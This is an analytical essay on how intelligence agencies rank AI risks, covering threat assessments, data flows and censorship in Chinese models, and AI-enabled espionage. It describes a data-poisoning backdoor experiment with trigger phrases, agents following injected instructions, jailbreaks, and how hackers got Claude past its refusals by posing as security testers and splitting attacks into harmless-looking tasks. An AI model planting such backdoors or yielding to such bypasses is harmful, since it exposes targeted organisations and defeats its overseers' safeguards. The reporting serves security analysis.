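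The agencies' short time horizon is a documented reason for this ranking, but they do not keep to it strictly. They project that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They also give quantum computing its own chapter, although no country has built a quantum computer able to break current encryption and the agencies call the timing unclear. That chapter is largely about the advantage the first country to succeed would gain over others. The agencies seem more willing to look far ahead when a rival might own the technology.

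Evidence of hostile acts is also much easier to find. In 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to gain access to American infrastructure for use in a crisis, and Salt Typhoon, which broke into American telecommunications networks. In 2026 the agencies reported that a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company days earlier. The agencies had no comparable record of AI escaping control. Their 2026 assessment used information available up to 14 March, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so next year's assessment will better show whether evidence of that kind changes the ranking.

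Lack of evidence only partly explains this ranking, because security officials do warn early about AI when they can imagine an attacker. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that the most advanced models could transform cyber operations within months. By mid-September reports of software vulnerabilities had reached record levels, but according to Martin nobody had yet seen a proportionate increase in attacks. Chen's warning about Claude Mythos also concerned what might happen.

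Agencies' legal duties may also matter, and the documents partly support this. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report*, which marks twenty-five years since the attacks of September 2001, describes how Congress rebuilt American intelligence around a particular enemy. President George W. Bush created the National Counterterrorism Center by executive order in August 2004, and Congress soon made it, by law, the main body for analysing intelligence on terrorism, except where both the terrorists and their activities were purely domestic. The committee's opening letter also groups today's dangers by who poses them, listing terrorists, adversary nations, malicious hackers and international criminals. It defines the main task as stopping threats "before they reach our shores or borders".

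US intelligence agencies' mandates may discourage them from studying hazards that have no foreign sponsor, but evidently do not prevent it. An intelligence officer could easily conclude that a model that goes wrong in a Californian data centre is outside the agencies' remit because the danger is domestic. However, the law requires their annual assessment to cover worldwide threats to national security, and the agencies once interpreted that broadly enough to include drought.

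The idea that funding goes to countering known enemies is entirely an inference. It is plausible because an agency that catches foreign hackers can show Congress what the money achieved, while an agency that prevents an accident has nothing to show. But an agency that wants to grow also has a reason to identify new dangers, and uncontrollable AI would be a major one.

Most explanations leave out political direction, although its influence on the American ranking is better documented than that of mandates or budgets. When Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, presented the 2026 assessment to the House committee on 19 March, she said that it followed the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). As a result, the assessment's list of top concerns for the American homeland starts with organised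 crime, drug trafficking and migration, and competition between major powers comes later.

Security agencies have a strong habit of ranking dangers higher when an enemy is behind them, but leaders can override it. Migration stands near the top of the list because the president wants it there, even though the agencies say that most of it is economic, so few of the migrants are hostile. A danger can also disappear from the list despite having an enemy behind it. In 2024 intelligence leaders linked AI-generated disinformation to Russia and to extremists in the Arabian Peninsula, but Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI's role in disinformation or election interference in 2026, after the Trump administration had dismantled programmes against misinformation. A president who was worried about misalignment could presumably move it up the list.

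### Warnings about the machines themselves

Some security officials have already gone further than the written assessment. Gabbard told the House committee that humans must remain in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She was describing the machines themselves as the potential threat, where a foreign power would normally be named. The remark is hard to dismiss as a personal worry, because she had said at the start that she was presenting the agencies' assessments and not her own opinions.

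Gabbard gave the danger from AI itself only one sentence in a long statement. She introduced her next point, about China's ambition to lead the world in AI, with "The IC assesses", the usual sign of a formal judgement by the Intelligence Community. She offered no such judgement about the danger from AI itself, and did not say how likely AI was to cause harm or when. Her statement shows that the leaders of American intelligence know of this danger, but not that they have studied it as closely as they study China.

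In 2026, the think tank CNAS published a report on misalignment in defence. Misalignment should concern any ministry that plans to give AI military tasks, because a commander would need to know about this fault in the country's own systems even if it had no foreign rivals. The AI Frontiers essay from the first section makes a similar argument against racing. These writers accept that national security comes first, but disagree with the agencies about what threatens it.

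The agencies have a small precedent for treating hazards and threats together. In part of one sentence in the 2026 chapter on weapons of mass destruction, they warn that advances in biotechnology could produce new biological threats and make the accidental release of pathogens more likely. A similar passage on AI could say that the same advances that help hackers may also make systems harder to control, and estimate how likely each outcome is.

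### The case for ranking rivals first

Some critics want the 2026 assessment to say more about adversaries. An analysis in The National Interest (2026) gives the agencies a strong grade for concentrating on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and rates the assessment as strategically sounder than the intelligence analysis in two other 2026 strategy documents. But it criticizes the agencies for hedging about adversaries' current cyber operations and about how a crisis over Taiwan would most likely unfold.

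The harm that cyberattacks already cause is a good reason to rank rival states above dangers from AI itself. According to Gabbard, North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 and used the money to help fund its regime and weapons. In 2024 criminals attacked the largest payment processor in American healthcare, which disrupted prescriptions and forced some ambulances to take patients elsewhere. China has access to infrastructure that it could disrupt in a war. Misaligned AI has caused no known damage on this scale, and an agency that neglected these attacks to study possible AI accidents would be failing the people it protects.

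Adversaries also respond to neglect. If American agencies stopped watching Chinese hackers, the hackers would notice and take advantage. The same neglect would not make a misaligned model more likely to appear, although the agencies might take longer to discover one.

Another argument is that a threat assessment that barely mentions misalignment may reflect a sensible division of labour. Intelligence agencies have a rare ability to discover what other governments hide. The companies that build American models can examine them far more closely than a spy could, and a regulator could require the companies to report what they find.

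This is the strongest defence of the ranking, but it depends on some other body dealing with the dangers that come from AI itself. China's internet regulator names loss of control as a core risk, though its framework is only guidance. If leaders learn about threats mainly from intelligence agencies, warnings about the dangers those agencies leave to others may never reach them with the same urgency. The ranking can then be wrong for the government as a whole, even if it is right for an intelligence service.

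The division of labour also fails when an accident happens abroad. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a powerful model and the authorities kept it secret, engineers at American companies would have no way to know. Intelligence officers might be the only people who could warn the US government, but an analyst trained to look for hostile intent could easily report the accident as an attack.

A high place on the list still leaves room for cooperation. In 2025 the agencies called China the primary source of the chemicals that drug traffickers use to make fentanyl, an opioid that kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. That October, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and Beijing agreed to stop the flow of those chemicals to North America. The U.S. Intelligence Community cites the agreement as proof that rival powers sometimes have common interests, but notes that traffickers continue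 to evade the controls. The two governments could act because they knew which companies to warn and which chemicals to license. Terrorists who misuse AI might give them similar targets. Misalignment involves no criminal to arrest, and the company that would have to change its behaviour may be one that its own government is relying on to stay ahead of rivals.

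## Foreign AI products as a suspected channel for spying and control

Governments suspect that foreign AI products used in their countries may pass users' data to the maker's government, contain hidden harmful behaviour, or give answers that carry that government's propaganda. They also worry that people will come to depend on a product that the supplier could cut off. The argument's second premise is that security officials see such products much as they see a rival's hackers. Whether they are right depends on how much of this has happened and how much is only possible.

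### Where users' data goes

A chatbot normally runs on its provider's computers. If an official asks one to shorten a confidential memo, the whole memo goes to those computers, where the provider can store it, read it or train a new model on it. Encryption protects the memo in transit, but the provider has to decrypt it before the model can process it. A government that can order the provider to hand over the memo doesn't need to break into the provider's systems to get it.

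Chinese law lets the government demand data from AI companies for intelligence work. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, cites the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges all organisations and citizens to support such work. He adds that Chinese developers promise to comply with "lawful" government requests even for data they store abroad, and that no independent court hears appeals against these requests. The CLOUD Act of 2018 gives American authorities a similar power over data that American companies hold abroad, but a company can challenge the demand before a judge.

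Investigators have shown that DeepSeek sent data to China. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company had passed users' prompts, without the users' consent, to Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance. The security firm Feroot found that code in DeepSeek's login page linked to the infrastructure of China Mobile, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) accused the app of siphoning data to China.

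These findings show that the data reaches Chinese companies, but none shows a Chinese intelligence officer reading a foreigner's prompts. The lack of direct proof is only weak evidence that the Chinese state isn't using the data, since a secret order to a company would leave no trace that a user could find.

Governments acted without proof of the second point. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after judging the company's answers about its practices insufficient. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices in February, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. The Czech government banned it from public administration in July. In the United States, Texas and other states acted well before the federal order of October 2026.

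These measures had different purposes. The Italian and South Korean regulators were enforcing privacy law, which a company can satisfy by changing its conduct. South Korea allowed downloads again after DeepSeek made changes. Australia acted on security advice about the risk to government systems. A company can do much less to address that kind of suspicion, because it can't change its home country's laws.

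China's Ministry of State Security warned on 8 June 2026 about "AI relay platforms", which resell access to many models through a single connection. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Chinese developers use them to reach Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, neither of which is officially available in mainland China. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found relays selling access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*.

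According to the Global Times, the ministry warned that relays' own servers store what users type, sometimes without proper encryption, and that some relays may resell it to developers as training data. Some charge for an expensive model and secretly supply a cheap one. Others send data overseas without the security assessment that Chinese law requires, which could leak business or even state secrets. The ministry also said that attackers could plant backdoors in relays to steal passwords or take control of a user's computer.

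Most of these accusations are against the middlemen, not the American laboratories. A Chinese engineer who uses Claude through a relay trusts two companies with each prompt, and the relay may well be the less careful one. But American laboratories also keep data. Anthropic, for example, required customers of its Fable 5 model to accept 30 days of data retention so it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A Chinese security officer has as much reason to worry about who could read those records as an American officer has to worry about who could read DeepSeek's.

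If a foreign state obtained a secret that a user had entered into an AI service, the outcome would be the same as in espionage. But because the user sends the secret voluntarily, this is much easier to prevent than hacking. An organisation can forbid its staff to enter sensitive material into the service, or run the model on its own computers.

### Hidden behaviour in models and chips

A backdoor in ordinary software consists of written instructions that an inspector could find. A language model's behaviour comes instead from billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces the desired text. A developer could plant a backdoor by including training examples in which a certain phrase is followed by harmful output, and the model would learn that connection along with everything else.

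An outsider might also be able to plant hidden behavior in a model by poisoning its training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on data poisoning up to that time. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed a few poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained some normal writing, then a trigger phrase, then random words. A successfully poisoned model wrote nonsense whenever a prompt contained the trigger phrase and behaved normally otherwise.

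About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. This was surprising because the largest model had read more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, and many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of it. The 250 documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest model trained on about 260 billion:

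420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

Anyone who can publish 250 web pages that a developer later collects might therefore be able to plant a backdoor. A Chinese agent could do this to an American model, so a buyer cannot tell from a model's nationality who has tampered with it. But writing nonsense is fairly harmless, and the study left open whether so few documents would be enough for larger models or for more dangerous behaviour, such as inserting security holes into code.

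Testing a model for a backdoor is difficult when the trigger is unknown. If the trigger is three specific words in a set order, from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possibilities. A tester who tried a thousand every second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. Testers have better methods, but finding no backdoor still doesn't prove that a model has none.

The best-known official test of Chinese models looked mainly for other weaknesses. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one part of the test, it used the models as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, and placed malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow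 these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

CAISI also tried jailbreaking the models, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

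When the results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". They do show that these models were unsafe for work that involves untrusted documents. But any attacker can exploit an agent that obeys planted instructions, so this defect differs from a backdoor for Beijing, and CAISI's key findings do not include a backdoor that DeepSeek planted. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) adds that DeepSeek had released a newer model the same week, which might already have made some results out of date.

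A later evaluation by the same agency makes it harder to blame the defect on the Chinese state. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested another Chinese model against 31 publicly known hijacking attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks that an automated system had tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models. A Chinese developer subject to the same laws as DeepSeek was evidently able to fix much of the problem.

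Remler would still worry about who learns of such defects first. Under rules from 2021, Chinese organisations must report security vulnerabilities to the authorities before making them public, so Chinese intelligence could exploit a weakness in a Chinese model before its foreign users knew about it. That possibility is a good reason for caution, though it isn't evidence that such an attack has happened.

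In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. If 20 per cent of its programs normally had such a flaw, a 50 per cent increase would bring the share to 30 per cent. These topics work like the trigger of a backdoor, since mentioning them makes flawed code more likely for the same programming task. But the effect may be unintended. Remler discusses the possibility that some politically aligned behaviour emerges from patterns in the training data without an engineer putting it there. Users would still get insecure code, but it would count as an attack only if the trigger was deliberate.

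China raised a similar suspicion about American hardware. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The US government had just allowed sales to resume. The regulator cited claims by American AI experts that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely, but its announcement included no technical evidence that the H20 contained such technology. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or "kill switches".

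The suspicion had a basis in American politics. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, so that smugglers could not divert them to China. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a request and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

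A check like this would reveal a chip's location without needing to read anything stored on it. An American official could regard it as a way to enforce the law, while a Chinese official would see foreign-made equipment sending its location to a foreign power. The Chinese official has no proof that the H20 does this, but the American proposal makes it reasonable to fear that future chips will.

Of the four suspicions, hidden behaviour most resembles hacking, because a deliberate backdoor would be access placed in advance. It also has the least public evidence of deliberate conduct. Experiments show that backdoors are possible, and evaluations show that some models are easy to attack, but neither shows that a government planted a backdoor.

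### Answers that follow the party line

The evidence of propaganda is much stronger. Chinese rules require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that subverts state power. Developers can comply by putting a filter on their website that blocks forbidden answers. They can also remove unwanted text from the training data, or reward the model for some answers and penalise it for others. A filter affects only people who use the website, but the effects of training remain when people run the model elsewhere.

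CAISI designed its test to detect what the models had learned. It asked them 190 questions in Chinese and English about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, from the Tiananmen Square massacre to China's invasion of Vietnam. It measured what percentage of the party's talking points appeared in the answers. Because CAISI ran the models on its own computers, no filter on a Chinese website could influence the result.

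Models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent. Remler gives the scores for two versions of DeepSeek-R1, and *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives those for the later V3.1.

| DeepSeek model | Released | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 25.7% | 15.9% |
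| V3.1 | August 2025 | 12% | 5% |

Remler concludes that Chinese models follow party ideology more closely with each new generation. The first two rows of the table support him, but the third does not. In December 2025 CAISI still described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, repeated about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese but 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had by then expanded its set of questions, so the Kimi scores can't be compared directly with those in the table.

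The difference between languages suggests that the main purpose is domestic censorship, because most people who ask questions in Chinese live in China. The original R1 even repeated fewer talking points in English than the American models. Foreigners are still affected, however. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that R1 distorted facts about Estonia, and other researchers found that Alibaba's Qwen3 systematically favoured China when comparing it with other countries.

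These tests measure what models write, not what readers come to believe. Someone who gets an evasive answer about Tiananmen may look elsewhere. Readers are more likely to miss a slant in the summary of a long document, because they asked for the summary to avoid reading the original.

Chinese officials have the same fear about Western models. Remler describes Chinese military commentators who warned in 2023 that training data full of Western political values could subtly influence users. American law doesn't require models to express those values, so the two cases are not equivalent. But a party that regards liberal ideas as a danger to its rule won't care much whether they got into a model through a legal requirement or through training data from the internet.

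Propaganda in an AI model is more like a foreign state broadcast than hacking, since nobody enters a system without permission and the Chinese government has published its requirements for models. Unlike most of a broadcaster's audience, though, users may not know whose model they are using. Remler reports that Cursor and Windsurf, two coding tools popular in Silicon Valley, built in models from the Chinese company Zhipu, and that users noticed only when Chinese characters appeared in their code.

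### A supplier who can cut users off

Dependence becomes dangerous when a customer can't quickly replace a service and the supplier's government can order it to stop. Cutting off access to an online model is technically easy, since the provider only has to refuse requests from certain accounts. Remler warns that the spread of cheap Chinese models could give Beijing this kind of leverage over other economies, though the clearest demonstrated case is American.

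On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not check the nationality of everyone who used the models through shared cloud services, so it shut off both models for all customers.

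According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. It said the method exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. The department withdrew the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

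Anthropic does not officially offer its models in mainland China, so the order mostly affected Americans and their allies. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that NATO and other organisations lost access without notice. The EU's cybersecurity agency had been negotiating to use Mythos only days earlier. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". Anthropic could no longer restore its own service, so Brussels opened talks with the White House.

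The European Commission's spokesman for technological sovereignty told Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. Politicians who agree on little else amplified calls for European control over AI. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) names among them Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, Jordan Bardella of the French far right and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right. French leaders also wanted more support for Mistral, the country's main developer of advanced models.

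The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes the suspension as a "kill switch" made real. It mentions two smaller precedents. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an order by Trump, and in 2025 a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him. The council warns that running American services in French data centres would not prevent a cut-off, because the company that controls the software would still have to obey the US government.

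These reactions show that a security measure against foreigners in general can make allies see American AI as a risk, even though they don't suspect the United States of preparing to attack them. The episode also shows that Washington can cut off its allies and will do so without consulting them. Some Europeans concluded more than that, but the episode isn't evidence that Washington used this power to extract a concession, since the reported reason was a fear of misuse and no public demand accompanied the order. That distinction may matter little to a hospital or ministry that loses a service in the middle of its work.

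When Anthropic restored access, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). A foreign customer could read that as confirming that a model's availability depends on American policy.

A foreign supplier that cuts off its AI service can do the same damage as sabotage without entering anyone's system. A victim of sabotage can repair its own network, but a customer that has been cut off needs another supplier or a copy of the model.

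### An open-weight model on a ministry's own machines

Suppose a small European country's foreign ministry wants AI to translate cables, summarise reports and write simple programs. It downloads GLM-5.2, whose parameters anyone may copy, and runs it on its own servers, with no outside connection. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that open weights like these let people run a model entirely outside its developer's app or online service. The table compares this arrangement with using the same model through its developer's website.

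| Suspicion | Through the maker's website | Offline at the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaches a foreign state | The maker receives every prompt and could have to share it | Disappears while the machines stay disconnected |
| Hidden behaviour | Possible, and the maker can change the model at any time | Possible, but the model stays as it was when downloaded |
| Propaganda | Can come from the model or from a filter | Only what the model has learned remains |
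| Cut-off by the supplier | Possible at any moment | Disappears for this copy, but not for later versions |

A model's parameters are only numbers and can't open a network connection, which removes the suspicion about data. The software around them can open one, so the ministry has to inspect that as well. Some older model file formats can run hidden commands when loaded, whereas newer ones, such as safetensors, store only the numbers. Once the system is installed, a disloyal employee could still leak secrets, but that danger doesn't depend on where the model was made.

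Hidden behaviour is the hardest suspicion to remove. Disconnecting the model prevents an attacker from sending it a trigger directly, but the ministry's work is reading documents that other people wrote. A trigger could arrive in a letter from an embassy, and the model might then leave a crucial paragraph out of its summary. The model could also write a program with a security hole, which hackers could exploit if the ministry installed the program on a connected computer.

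The ministry does have one advantage over users of the website, because its copy of the model never changes. A test it runs today will still apply next year, and it can share the results with other governments that hold the same file. The maker could replace the model on the website at any time. CAISI also downloaded the parameters for its tests of GLM-5.2, and it warns that the developer's online service might produce different results.

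Disconnecting a model does not remove the slant it has learned. Remler reports that a DeepSeek model running on Microsoft's cloud still followed Chinese censorship about Taiwan and Tiananmen. The ministry could retrain its copy. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions censored in China. But retraining corrects only the biases that somebody thought to look for, and a diplomat might care about an obscure border dispute that nobody checked.

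A ministry that chose an American model would still face bias. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* tested DeepSeek and other models on foreign-policy crises and warns that off-the-shelf models often prefer escalation. Experienced people would need to check any of these models' advice on how to respond to, for example, a naval incident.

No government can cut the ministry off by recalling a file it already holds. But the file will become outdated, and the Chinese developer could stop publishing new versions, or its government could forbid it to. The ministry would then have time to find a replacement, unlike Anthropic's customers on 12 June.

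Remler accepts that running a model locally stops data from flowing to China but denies that this contains the risk. He argues that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor, and that widespread use of Chinese models would give their developers influence over chip design. The concern about code applies to the ministry, which can limit the danger by having people review every program. The concern about chips depends on how many others use Chinese models, so it is more an argument for a national policy on them than a reason to fear a locally run model.

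The disconnected Chinese model puts the ministry at less risk of having its data collected or its access cut off than an American model it can reach only online. The ministry can also examine the Chinese model's parameters for hidden behaviour, though it may have more confidence in an American maker's intentions. A ban based only on the developer's nationality ignores these differences. A more exact rule would depend on the task. For example, the ministry might let the Chinese model translate foreign newspapers but keep it away from briefings on Taiwan and from any code that runs on the embassy network.

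## A rival's AI as a hacking weapon, a secret to steal and a target

A ministry that runs a foreign model offline avoids most of that product's risks, but a rival can still use AI to attack the ministry's other computers. Models can now do much of the work of breaking into a network. A rival also has reason to steal models, and could sabotage the data centres where companies train them. An intelligence service therefore has to consider AI and hacking together, whichever country's products its government buys.

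### The espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025, spent ten days working out its extent and banned the accounts as it found them. It confirmed that the hackers broke into a handful of the targets.

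Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The hackers got around the training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, which hid the larger purpose from Claude.

People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Claude did most of the rest, from mapping the networks to sorting stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. But the hackers had to check its results, because some of the passwords it reported did not work and some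 of the discoveries it presented as important were public information.

Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's account, because the company named no victims, did not explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state, and published none of the technical traces that defenders usually share, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quoted security specialists who doubted that the hackers had got so much independent work out of a model when defenders could not. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because someone who spends five minutes choosing a target does little of the work but makes the most important decision. Anthropic sells AI to defenders and recommends in its report on the attack that they use it, which is a reason for caution, but a company has little reason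 to invent a story in which its own product helps spies.

According to Anthropic, the hackers were Chinese and used an American model, Claude, so removing DeepSeek from every US government computer would not have stopped them. Anthropic could intervene because the hackers used Claude through the company's service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company could have seen their requests or cut off their access.

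### Britain's simulated attacks

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

Such exercises test individual skills, whereas a real attack combines many of them. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10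 attempts.

A small gain in reliability can make a large difference to an attack with so many steps. If every step had the same chance of success and a single failure ended the attempt, the chances of finishing would be:

0.963³² ≈ 0.30

0.984³² ≈ 0.60

A model would then need to improve by only about two percentage points per step to double its success rate. This is a simplification, because a real model can retry a failed step.

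Ten attempts are also too few to measure progress precisely. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, the newer one would still get six or more of their nine combined successes by chance about 18 per cent of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress.

These results make Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 more plausible, although AISI tested later models and used networks it had built for the purpose. They also show that Chen Yixin had reason to call Mythos a danger to China.

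### Spies in the laboratories

A government that believes AI is this useful to an attacker will also want to stop its rival from stealing it. In January 2026 American prosecutors won a conviction against a former Google engineer on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working as chief technology officer of an AI start-up in China. The House Select Committee on China calls this the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

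Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 to expect more such cases. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, as saying that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models. H.R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, said that counterterrorism work after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American firms.

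The danger of Chinese spying on AI laboratories is credible, although the witnesses mostly described what China would want to do and the article reports no newly discovered spy in a laboratory. China's intelligence service has an obvious motive, the engineer's case shows that an insider can take valuable files, and an agency that waited for proof of each theft would usually act too late. According to Defense One, the White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI but has not given it a dedicated counterintelligence programme like the one for quantum technology.

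### Copying a model by asking it questions

American accusations of theft are mostly about distillation. To improve its model at programming, a company can send thousands of problems to a stronger model and train its own model to produce answers like the ones it gets back. It can also have the stronger model grade answers from the company's model, then use the grades to decide which answers to reward in training.

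In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models on an industrial scale, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it wanted to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, programming, analysing data and images |
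| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and coordinating tools |

Anthropic said it had traced some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and that others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity on their services, although not all of Google's cases came from China.

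Two months later, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), by the House Select Committee on China, turned these complaints into proposals for Congress. The committee wants the government to treat unauthorised distillation as industrial espionage and consider placing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the list of foreign companies that face export restrictions. It would also treat using false accounts, or breaching terms of service that forbid customers to train competing models, as technology transfer that the government controls.

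Distilling a model is only partly like espionage. A hacker who steals a model's parameters gets the whole model and can run it immediately. A company that distils a model gets only its answers, which the provider sends because it believes it is serving an ordinary customer. The company still needs its own model, engineers and chips, and it ends up with an imitation. If each of the 16 million answers contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, or about 6 per cent of the text on which Anthropic and its British partners trained the largest model in their poisoning experiment. That model was small by commercial standards. Answers from a strong model can be much more useful than ordinary text, but they can only supplement a laboratory's own training.

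Even so, using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get a service deceives its owner, whether or not anyone has broken into anything. The committee acknowledges that its report uses "steal" in a broad sense and that existing law does not clearly cover all the conduct it describes, but the report's title conveys neither caveat.

The committee also claims that China could not have a competitive AI industry without Western technology, including abilities stolen from American models. The published evidence does not support this. Anthropic's figures show how many questions the laboratories asked, but not how much their models improved as a result. An analysis in Just Security makes the more defensible claim that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone.

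Many of the relay services that give Chinese users access to American models send their traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom. The committee concludes that bodies that answer to the Chinese state can access every prompt, but encryption normally prevents a network company from reading the traffic it carries. The relay itself can read the prompts, which is why China's Ministry of State Security later warned developers about these services.

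Xiao Qian replied to the committee's report a week later in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. Xiao points out that distillation is a common technique, that its legal status is unclear and that American companies have used similar methods on one another. Xiao argues that calling distillation a security threat helps companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide who may use advanced AI, and that poorer countries will have to accept those companies' rules or spend years building their own models.

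Xiao is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and Anthropic agrees that laboratories routinely distil their own models. But Xiao's reply does not address the false accounts, which are the strongest part of the American complaint. It also omits Anthropic's warning that models distilled without authorisation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If Anthropic is right, unauthorised distillation makes misuse easier, which would give China reason to worry too.

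### Would states sabotage a rival's superintelligence?

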